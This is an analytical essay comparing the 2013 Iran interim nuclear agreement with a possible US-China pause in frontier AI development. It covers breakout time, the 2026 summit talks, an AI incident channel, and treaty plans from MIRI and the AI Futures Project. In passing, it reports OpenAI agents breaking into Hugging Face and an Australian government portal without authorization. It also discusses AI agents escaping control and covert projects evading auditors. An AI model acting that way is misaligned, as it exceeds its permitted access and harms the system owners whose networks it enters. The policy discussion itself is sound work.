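Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the agreement "an historic mistake" on the day it was concluded. In *Excerpts from Prime Minister Netanyahu's Remarks on Iran* (2013), he complained that the world's leading powers had accepted enrichment in Iran for the first time and had given up sanctions that took years to build in exchange for concessions Iran could cancel in weeks. Some American senators worried about the comprehensive agreement to come. The Jerusalem Post's *Kerry*, a report on an April 2014 hearing, quotes Senator Robert Menendez objecting to a deal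 that would dismantle the whole sanctions regime in return for six to 12 months of warning.

Netanyahu had a point about reversibility. Albright, who supported the interim terms, agreed that Iran could undo all of them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) adds that analysts could not identify even a hypothetical way of disabling centrifuges that would take more than six months to reverse. Only the dilution of the 20% enriched uranium would outlast the agreement, since Iran would need many months to make that material again.

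President Obama answered his critics at a forum in Washington two weeks after the agreement (Obama 2013, *Remarks and a Question-and-Answer Session at the Saban Forum*). He said the United States had only "turned the spigot slightly" on sanctions and could tighten them again if Iran did not negotiate in good faith. He argued that Russia, China, Japan and South Korea were all enforcing sanctions at some cost and would lose patience if Washington refused to test a diplomatic solution. He added that without an agreement, Iran would have spent the same six months installing advanced centrifuges and building the Arak reactor. He put the odds of an acceptable final agreement at no better than even.

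Events mostly supported Obama's view on leverage. The sanctions coalition held until 2015, and the relief stayed small. In July 2014 the US government estimated that Iran's economy was still about 25% smaller than it would have been if its earlier growth had continued, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

Netanyahu was closer to the truth on enrichment. The interim agreement gave Iran no right to enrich, as Obama insisted, but its text already described a final deal with "a mutually defined enrichment programme", and the 2015 agreement allowed one. Activities that a temporary agreement allows to continue become hard to prohibit later. If a first-phase pause let companies keep automating their own research, a comprehensive treaty would probably have to accept some of that automation too.

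### After the American withdrawal

In May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the 2015 agreement (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Iran was still complying at the time. In January 2019 the US director of national intelligence repeated the estimate that Iran would need about a year to produce enough fissile material for a nuclear weapon. In May 2019 Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits one at a time, notifying the IAEA in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) gives later US estimates.

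| When | Estimated breakout time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the interim agreement | 2 to 3 months | Arms Control Association |
| Same period | at least 1 to 1.6 months | Albright |
| After Iran removed its 20% gas | at least 1.9 to 2.2 months | Albright |
| Under the 2015 agreement | about 12 months | Obama administration |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | as little as one week | Congressional Research Service |
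| May 2025 | probably less than one week | Congressional Research Service |

State Department officials said that by then, going back to the old limits would not have restored the full year, because Iran had learned to operate better centrifuges and no agreement could undo that knowledge. AI research findings would be just as permanent, and they are much easier to copy.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities*, the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, and in February 2026 the United States and Israel began a larger offensive. In June 2026 Washington and Tehran signed another interim agreement. Fishel, Nagle and Demissie (2026), in *Key takeaways from the 14-point memorandum of understanding between US, Iran*, report that it stopped the fighting for 60 days while the two sides negotiated. Axios, in *Breaking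 down the billions Iran could receive under Trump's deal* (2026), expected it to let Iran sell oil freely during those 60 days, whereas the 2013 agreement did not let Iran increase its oil sales.

### Defining an AI pause by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 would apply the same measure to AI. The parties would limit capability rather than model size, choosing a level from which even a skilled and well-funded team would need a set time to develop a dangerous system. The proposal defines such a system as one that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. It recommends a breakout time of two to three years because the estimate could be badly wrong and the true figure should be at least one year, to give governments time to respond.

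Breakout time is attractive as a measure because one number can cover several limits. A pause that permitted a stronger model but fewer chips might have the same breakout time as one that permitted a weaker model and twice as many chips. If someone published a method that made training much more efficient, the parties could restore the original breakout time by lowering the permitted capability or the number of chips.

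By the proposal's own estimates, though, a halt alone would not be enough. The proposal estimates that self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current pace, which is already less than the target. It therefore calls for companies to destroy the weights of their strongest models, including GPT-6. But open-weight models are six to eight months behind by its estimate, or about four by Epoch AI's, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Deleting the leading models would gain some months at most, so the rest of the margin would have to come from tight limits on chips, a much larger demand than a six-month halt.

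Breakout time is also much harder to estimate for AI than for uranium. A unit of enrichment work is the same in any plant, and the United States had some of Iran's first-generation centrifuges running at home to check its assumptions. AI has no equivalent of the 25 kilograms, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. AI development also speeds itself up, because a stronger model helps its developers build the next one, whereas having half a bomb's worth of enriched uranium does not help anyone enrich the other half. The closest equivalent to the American centrifuge tests would be giving a team a permitted model and some chips to see how far it got, but that experiment would itself be frontier development.

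### One weaker party or two peers

Iran's enrichment plants were in known locations, the IAEA had been reporting on them for a decade, and inspectors could weigh the uranium. A model's weights are harder to track because they are a file that someone can copy in secret before deleting the original. Chips are easier to count. The September proposal points out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, while centrifuge parts have several suppliers. ASML makes about 60 of these machines a year, and each costs $200 million to $400 million. Having a single supplier would help control future chips, but a large stock already exists and nobody monitors it well.

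The more important difference is political. Iran had no bomb, and sanctions had cut its oil revenue by more than half. It accepted limits and inspectors, while the six powers eased some economic pressure but accepted no limits on their own nuclear programs. In a US-China pause, both countries would have to stop something they value and let the other verify that they had stopped. China helped negotiate the 2013 agreement, so both governments have experience with such a deal, but only on the side asking for limits.

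If Iran had cheated, the six powers could have restored the sanctions at modest cost to themselves and without changing their own nuclear programs. In a US-China pause, the most obvious response to cheating by either country would be for the other to resume development, which would end the pause.

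## What Washington and Beijing have agreed and refused in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Their governments now have a dialogue on AI and have agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Neither government has offered to slow its own frontier development. Trump has publicly refused more than once. Chinese officials criticized the idea at first and have since avoided a direct answer.

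### Geneva in 2024 and Beijing in May 2026

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans called them "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, describes the results as modest. The main result came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement of principle included no means of checking compliance and probably did not require either country to change anything. Formal talks on AI risks then stopped until 2026.

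Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. China's foreign ministry said afterward that the two presidents had a "constructive exchange" on AI and would start a dialogue between their governments. The newsletter post *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that the ministry gave no details of the dialogue's scope or content.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal groups. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had spoken more broadly before the summit, urging both countries to "check brakes before setting off". *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun likewise said the two leading AI powers need to work together. But a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security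 studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complained that China had published no clear agenda, which left the Americans to propose many of the topics.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. They began about four months later.

### The September talks and the incident channel

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and the US will hold further AI safety talks in Shenzhen in two months"), they agreed on a formal dialogue that would include an emergency hotline for AI incidents. Bessent hoped to start work on protocols for the main risks, which he listed as AI agents that escape control, non-state actors and attacks on computer networks.

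He also said that AI companies could slow their research at any time and were responsible for what their agents did, citing an OpenAI agent that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the same month he said that the United States could not pause because China would not. Together, these remarks left any slowdown to the companies, while their own employees were asking the government to make one possible.

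The first session of the dialogue was part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This was practical because the trade negotiators already met regularly. However, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt talks about AI, and the officials in the room may know more about trade than about how AI models are trained.

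Both governments divide responsibility for frontier AI among several offices. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices with something to contribute and finds that none "clearly owns" model evaluation, release decisions or diplomacy to reduce the risks. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up classified evaluations focused on cyber risks, but companies take part voluntarily. In China, ministries, security services and the army share responsibility. Before agreeing to a first-phase pause, each government would have to choose which of its offices could determine whether a training run was forbidden.

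Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments announced the results separately, the Americans in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the American text covers the same technology as the Chinese one. The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both texts, which differ slightly:

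| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a communication channel | The same |

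Read literally, these texts commit the two governments to one more exchange of views and to building a channel, for which they set no date. They do not define an incident or require either government to report one. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a bulletin on the agreement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds nothing on either point.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw these arrangements as an effort to make the improved relationship last by making it depend less on the two leaders personally.

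Bessent wanted a channel that would let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. By mid-November it was still mostly a proposal. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

One detailed proposal, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, would have the two governments exchange technical information regularly, so that the channel would already be working when an emergency came. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. The governments would use different channels to discuss attacks that one blamed on the other. Reporting would be voluntary, and neither side would take on enforceable commitments.

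### Did the November follow-up take place?

The leaders certainly met. It is less clear whether officials also held the separate AI dialogue that both governments had announced for November.

Bessent described his plans for the Shenzhen dialogue in New York on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that it would cover testing methods and a direct channel for alerts. A fuller version of the story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), quotes him as hoping that the two sides would exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This went further than the September texts, but it was still an exchange of methods. Neither government would have to hold back a model that failed a test.

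Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story.

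That would extend the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to military force in general. But both accounts come from American officials in television interviews. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work. The arrangement also concerns how armies use AI, so it would not affect how fast companies develop it.

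On November 24, the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the officials' dialogue as scheduled for November. If it happened, it produced no widely reported agreement. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The pressure for more

Demands from outside government grew during the summer. The July letter from employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to support work on tools for pacing AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that AI development had to slow down because researchers were warning that self-improving systems could become hard to control. He thought a slowdown would require cooperation with China, though he also wanted to keep China from becoming the dominant AI power. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, who run two of Anthropic's main competitors, later endorsed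 the essay.

On September 23, the day before Trump and Xi's talks, seventeen Democratic senators went further and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led their letter. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they wanted a formal agreement covering how the two countries develop, test and use advanced models. They also wanted Trump to raise the subject with Xi himself rather than leave it entirely to lower-level officials.

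The senators emphasized verification. They cited the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow as evidence that rivals can check each other's compliance, and called for a similar commitment to detailed technical work. They did not say how long a pause should last or what it should stop, so the letter is better evidence of political interest in a pause than of agreement on its terms.

The senators also thought that safeguards in both countries were inadequate. Testing models before release is voluntary for American companies. China reportedly requires testing and registration for some AI applications, but the senators were unsure how consistently it applied those rules. They did not want stronger US rules to wait for an agreement with China.

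House Democrats, including Sara Jacobs and Ami Bera, had asked for sustained talks on AI safety in a separate letter on September 18. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, was pressing Trump to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The two demands are compatible, but Trump could not easily have pursued both at one summit.

### Trump's refusal

On the morning of his talks with Xi, Trump said that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reprinted the remark from Bloomberg. He had earlier dismissed fears that AI might threaten humanity's existence as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. In Shenzhen, on the day he spoke of minimum guardrails, he also said he opposed "strong regulations that seek to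 control and suppress SI" and would not allow them.

His main reason is still that restrictions would make the United States lose its lead. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but a weaker one against the senators' proposal, since a mutual pause would hold China back too. It applies to that proposal only if one also assumes that China would cheat or would use the time to catch up in some way the pause did not cover.

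Cheating is a more serious worry than China using a pause to catch up. China would most likely catch up through chips, but Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". If he is right, they could not close that gap during a pause of a few months.

### Amodei's post and Beijing's answer

On December 6 Amodei wrote on X that American companies should not pause alone, but that he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He called the chances of one "very low", particularly of keeping it in place for long, and added, "but we should try". According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he believed a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety and on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend).

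A first-phase pause would avoid part of Amodei's objection because it would not have to last long. It would also achieve less, since six months without frontier development cannot provide an extra year of research unless the parties renew the pause or safety researchers work much faster during it.

Amodei thought a gradual slowdown was more realistic, and Anthropic had just announced some slowdown steps of its own. In his plan, democracies would tighten security and export controls, which would constrain China, and China would limit its own AI because AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule. But Beijing regards export controls as hostile, and tightening them could make it less willing to agree to anything verifiable. If China still slowed down for its own reasons, the United States would have no agreed way to check.

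On December 8, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about Amodei's comments. She neither accepted nor rejected a pause. *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (The News International, 2026) quotes her as saying that governments must "accurately gauge the appropriate level of regulation and governance" and promptly improve their measures to stop AI "getting out of control". She said China wanted "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework based on broad consensus.

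Mao's statement did not amount to agreement. A framework that needs broad consensus could take years, while a first-phase pause would start with two countries. But she accepted that AI could get out of control, did not repeat the charges that Chinese officials and media had made in September, and left room for further talks.

### Chinese suspicion of American motives

In September, Chinese leaders and state-backed media had accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to keep the United States ahead. Trump suspected that similar warnings were helping China. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) also states in its headline that each country sees the other as the problem.

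China has a more concrete complaint about chips. In a November 12 editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) ("China-US dialogue and cooperation on AI help manage risks"), China Daily accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports. The newspaper still supported dialogue, and it asked the United States not to politicize technical questions. Four days after the editorial, and three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced further limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centers abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

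In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued that a fair arrangement would need reciprocity, with both countries exchanging incident reports and evaluation methods. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. She also worried that Washington might use AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian models, open-source software and scientific exchange. She would probably consider a pause unfair if it froze Chinese laboratories while American export controls continued.

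They disagreed about who should take part. Cai argued that a few technological powers should not govern AI as a closed club. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested extending the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy think tank, argued that only China and the United States could lead the world toward effective governance. None of these scholars proposed a pause, but Beijing could use the think tank's view to defend starting one with two countries, perhaps by inviting other governments to join later.

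### Four kinds of advice

American policy institutes advised the negotiators on options ranging from technical exchange to pacing. Brookings recommended starting with shared technical work on narrowly defined risks. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua recommended much the same, calling a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and proposing exchanges on safety evaluation, joint exercises based on hypothetical incidents, and talks to agree on terminology. This modest program is probably achievable because analysts in both capitals support it, but it would let both countries continue frontier development at full speed.

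The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has favored parallel national action, in which each government regulates its own companies. Neither would have to admit foreign inspectors or wait for the other to sign anything. The senators' wish for immediate domestic safeguards fits this approach. But neither side would gain much assurance about the other, so companies and officials could keep saying that they cannot slow down because of China.

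The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to go further and include a serious conversation about humans losing control of the most advanced models. It argued that recent incidents with rogue AI had made the timing critical. That month the two governments agreed to build the emergency channel it had recommended, but they have given no public sign of taking up the pacing of AI development.

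The Council on Foreign Relations recommended a narrow dialogue under maximum pressure. This is closest to what Washington did in November, when it tightened chip controls in the same week as the summit. If the council is right that nobody could verify limits on China's AI, the United States loses no useful agreement by applying pressure, but if some limits could be verified, the pressure may prevent a deal that would have slowed both countries. The council's disagreement with the Center for American Progress is therefore largely about what inspectors could detect, which neither government has yet tried to find out.

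In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The China-US AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), Gilad Abiri suggests that the talks turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. That would turn an exchange of testing methods into an obligation to test. It would still fall short of a pause, since a company could meet every requirement and keep training a stronger model.

### How far the incident channel is from a pause

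A government would use the channel to report a problem after it had happened, and only if it chose to. The channel could work as intended while both countries trained models as fast as they could. The agreement on the channel contains nothing that a first-phase pause would need: it doesn't limit training, require either country to declare chips or data centers, or provide for inspections.

A staffed channel could still be useful. Xiao warned that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. An obvious case would be an American agent that broke into a Chinese network by accident. This is no longer far-fetched, since an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered the intrusion, provided that the company had told Washington about it.

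That condition could be a problem because companies usually know about an incident first, and a channel between governments does not by itself make them report it. A pause would also depend on companies reporting to governments, and they would have to report much more.

Running the channel could help prepare for a pause. The two governments would have to name responsible officials, agree on what counts as a serious incident and get used to answering each other's questions. A pause would need such officials to handle disputes, as the commission of experts did under the 2013 agreement with Iran. If officials also exchanged testing methods, as Bessent hoped, they might arrive at a common way to measure whether a new model is more capable than any existing one.

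But the two governments would learn little about verification from incident reports, because a government that receives a warning learns only what the sender chose to disclose and cannot tell how many incidents went unreported. An exchange of declarations covering each country's largest AI data centers and the companies using them would be a small step toward a pause, but the September texts do not mention one.

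## How two comprehensive plans would begin

Researchers have written at least two detailed plans for a comprehensive AI treaty between the United States and China. One is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, and the other is from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Both groups want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, because they think nobody yet knows how to control it. Their final goals go far beyond a first-phase pause, but the opening stages of both plans address whether two rivals should stop first or learn to check each other first.

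*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a newsletter post by thezvi, reports that the loudest objection to the AI Futures Project's plan is that superintelligence is a long way off, so there is no reason to sacrifice a lot to slow down. The objection also applies to MIRI's final agreement, which would require greater sacrifices. It is weaker against MIRI's first stages, which would burden AI companies very little.

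### The agreement MIRI drafted

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of an agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors would monitor those runs. The ceiling is low by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much compute. Owners would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Research toward more capable general AI would become illegal, because better algorithms could otherwise make up for smaller training runs. The halt might last for decades, but companies could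 go on serving customers with existing models.

Scher and colleagues admit that no government has the political will for this today. In an appendix, they describe a six-stage sequence that starts with much easier steps. They call it a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

In Stage One, the two presidents would issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They would promise not to use AI for certain purposes, and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Both governments would start tracking chips and research, make limited declarations of what they found, and pay for early work on verification. Neither would yet check much beyond what it could observe by itself.

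Stage Two would add secure communication channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials. Once a year, each government would confidentially tell the other the purpose, capabilities and hardware of its most consequential AI systems, and the location and size of the data centers that run them. Model weights and algorithms would stay secret. The governments would also notify each other before training runs and releases above an agreed size. These notices would be hard to check from outside, but exchanging them would at least require the governments to agree on what counts as a run and how to measure it.

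In Stage Three, they would negotiate the whole package, including the training ban, the monitored facilities and the limits on research. Meanwhile, inspectors would test ways to verify what chips are being used for. The appendix describes this stage as a move to "verified limitations", but the steps it lists are mostly negotiations and trials. It also mentions "safety and development commitments" without saying what they are.

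The agreement takes effect in Stage Four, the first stage that clearly stops anyone from training a stronger model. In Stage Five, governments would use the time to work on alignment, unemployment and the concentration of power. In Stage Six, they would build superintelligence safely.

The appendix gives no dates or conditions for moving from one stage to the next. Scher and colleagues expect governments to take larger steps as political will grows. Some conditions follow from the steps. Inspectors in Stage Three would need the declarations from Stage Two, and neither government would sign the ban if the trials had failed. But a government that wanted to delay could stay in Stage Three for years without breaking a promise.

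By this measure, the United States and China have made little progress. In September 2026 they agreed to build an incident channel, which resembles the first item in Stage Two. They have not announced a pledge on cyberattacks, which belongs to Stage One, or an exchange of declarations.

Delay would also weaken the ban. The paper cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the first three stages took two years, a run at the 10^24 FLOP limit would produce a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train today, about twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. To keep the ban as strict as it would be today, negotiators would have to lower the limit to about 10^23 FLOP.

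A first-phase pause would fit between Stages Two and Three. It would bring the halt forward from Stage Four, so inspectors could run their trials on a rule that was in force.

### Plan A's first years

Plan A is a year-by-year story that runs to 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which announced the plan in July 2026, describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years. The American government makes only good decisions, while China behaves as the AI Futures Project expects it would in reality.

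In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the deal begins. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move almost all of them into "whitesites", data centers that the other country can audit. The team expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because the largest data centers are hard to hide and chipmakers know their customers.

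The project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could still keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's authors, puts the middle estimate at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. MIRI's draft, by contrast, is meant to leave no group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored.

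Auditors also need to know what the chips they have found are doing. Astral Codex Ten reports that the technology to monitor this would take one to two years to get ready. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, puts the cost of the first equipment in the single-digit billions of dollars. After that, monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. These costs are small compared with what companies spend on the chips, so engineers could reasonably start work on the technology before any deal exists.

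Plan A has two halts. The better-known one comes in the mid-2030s, when verification is already working. *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of the scenario, describes an earlier one, in which the whole world pauses all new training runs as soon as the two countries have declared their computing power. Inspectors would probably check this by confirming that chips were running only existing models. Training resumes after long negotiations.

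| When | What happens in Plan A | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 or 2029 | The US president decides to seek a deal | 80,000 Hours |
| Start of the deal | Both countries declare their computing power, then new training runs stop | *Executive summary* |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under a ceiling that both countries raise together | Astral Codex Ten |
| Mid-2030s | Progress halts at AI about as capable as the best human experts | 80,000 Hours |
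| 2040 | Superintelligence arrives | AI Futures Project |

Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause in frontier research, but Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that "in some sense it's not actually a pause, and in some sense it is". Between the two halts, companies would make their models more capable at roughly the speed of recent decades. The deal would prevent them from using automated AI research to go much faster.

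When training resumes, companies would have to publish their algorithms and training methods, but not their model weights. MIRI's approach would instead make much of the same research illegal. Publication lets outsiders judge whether a company is doing something dangerous, but it also helps anyone with hidden chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the scenario, estimates that covert projects could use about 38% of all progress under full publication and 7% under the strictest secrecy. It also estimates that the outside world would have 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions under full publication and none under the strictest secrecy.

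One commenter on the plan thought this was a fatal flaw, because published research might lead to an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. He would restrict publication and let only researchers with security clearances see advanced work. An author replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. The dispute matters less for a six-month pause, since few discoveries reach a finished model that quickly, but negotiators would still have to decide whether companies could publish what they learned during the first phase.

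### Stopping first or checking first

MIRI's researchers want the longest halt, but their staged path begins with three stages of talks and trials before anyone stops. The AI Futures Project's scenario stops new training almost immediately and improves the checks afterward, even though the group wants training to continue for years.

A complete halt to training may be easier to verify than a limit on capability. To enforce a limit that changes over time, inspectors have to measure each new model and judge how it was trained. Under a complete halt, they only have to establish that the chips are running old models. Even that is difficult, because a company could use the answers its model produced during the halt to train a successor later. This check would be crude, but inspectors could start it sooner.

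MIRI's main text makes a strong case against putting off restraint. Nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous abilities, so developers may pass that point before anyone notices. Once a model exists that is dangerous or can do most AI research by itself, a ban on training is no longer enough. Governments would also have to control how people use the model, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Each year of delay also lets more chips spread around the world and gives governments more time to build secret data centers.

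These arguments count against the first three stages of MIRI's own appendix. Scher and colleagues defend the staged path as practical, because arms control has usually grown in steps and governments can take the first steps now. They would start the ban in Stage Four without waiting for ideal technology. Inspectors would begin with physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring built into them.

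The AI Futures Project worries that governments would waste a pause that began too early. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that a badly run slowdown can leave the world worse off than before. It might use up the leading country's head start and the political will for a better slowdown, while chips accumulate that would make the race afterward faster. Safety research on today's models might also be of little use for later ones. A long pause before 2017, when researchers invented the transformer (the design behind today's language models), would have produced safety work that was mostly obsolete a few years later.

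But the same co-author still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than none. The post gives personal estimates of the chance of a great future:

- 95% with ten years of a well-run Plan A
- 50% with ten years of crude limits on computing power that cannot separate safety work from other research
- 20% with no slowdown

These are guesses about a decade rather than six months, but they suggest that someone who worries a lot about bad pauses can still prefer a crude pause to continuing at full speed.

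The scenario in Plan A starts the deal about a year before AI can fully automate coding, but *Additional research for Plan A* is closer to MIRI on timing. It says that a significantly earlier start would be even better, because a hidden project is more dangerous once AI can do much of the research. There may be more political will later, when AI has changed more of people's lives, but by then it could be too late.

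Astral Codex Ten reports the team's estimate that a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A hidden stock of that size would not matter much over six months, which is a good argument for accepting weak verification early. But the estimate assumes that auditors are watching the other 98.5%, and a first-phase pause would begin before they could do that well. The larger danger in a short pause may be forbidden work in known data centers.

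Kokotajlo has since moved toward a third order of steps. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. The United States could start without waiting for a deal or new monitoring equipment, but it would be restraining itself without any assurance from China, and Treasury Secretary Bessent and most of Washington have ruled that out. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

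### The chips that pile up during a halt

Plan A would let countries keep building data centers while it slowed research on algorithms. The extra computing power is meant for safety research and for training methods that are safer but less efficient. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that this would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous, because the race would resume with far more chips than before. On his reading of the plan, software progress stops around 2030, while the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and about another hundredfold by 2040.

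The scenario's solution is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", in which China would build its new data centers in Canada and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its chips there rather than let its rival seize them, leaving both with roughly what they had at the start.

Neither government seems likely to agree to this. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, points out that each country would give its rival power over much of its economy without any agreed procedure for settling smaller disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban the technique but Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents shout and threaten each other until Xi gives way. A member of the Plan A team replied that the team would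 gladly adopt a better procedure, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present.

A six-month pause would not need the foreign data centers, because far fewer chips would accumulate in that time. The parties would still need a way to settle disputes, since one dispute over a suspicious training run could take up much of the six months.

### Whether a halt needs an exit plan

The AI Futures Project calls proposals to shut down frontier development "Plan S", and MIRI's agreement is the most detailed of them. Supporters of Plan A object that a shutdown will not last, so it needs a way out from the start. One of them estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. At a constant rate, that is about 7% a year, or 3–4% over six months. The risk is probably higher than average in the early months of a new deal, as it was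 with the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, which nearly failed in its first week.

If the deal is likely to end anyway, the two countries have to make progress while it lasts. Under Plan A, they would carefully train models up to the level of the best human experts, stop there, and have huge numbers of these models work on alignment for up to a decade. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in ten years by themselves.

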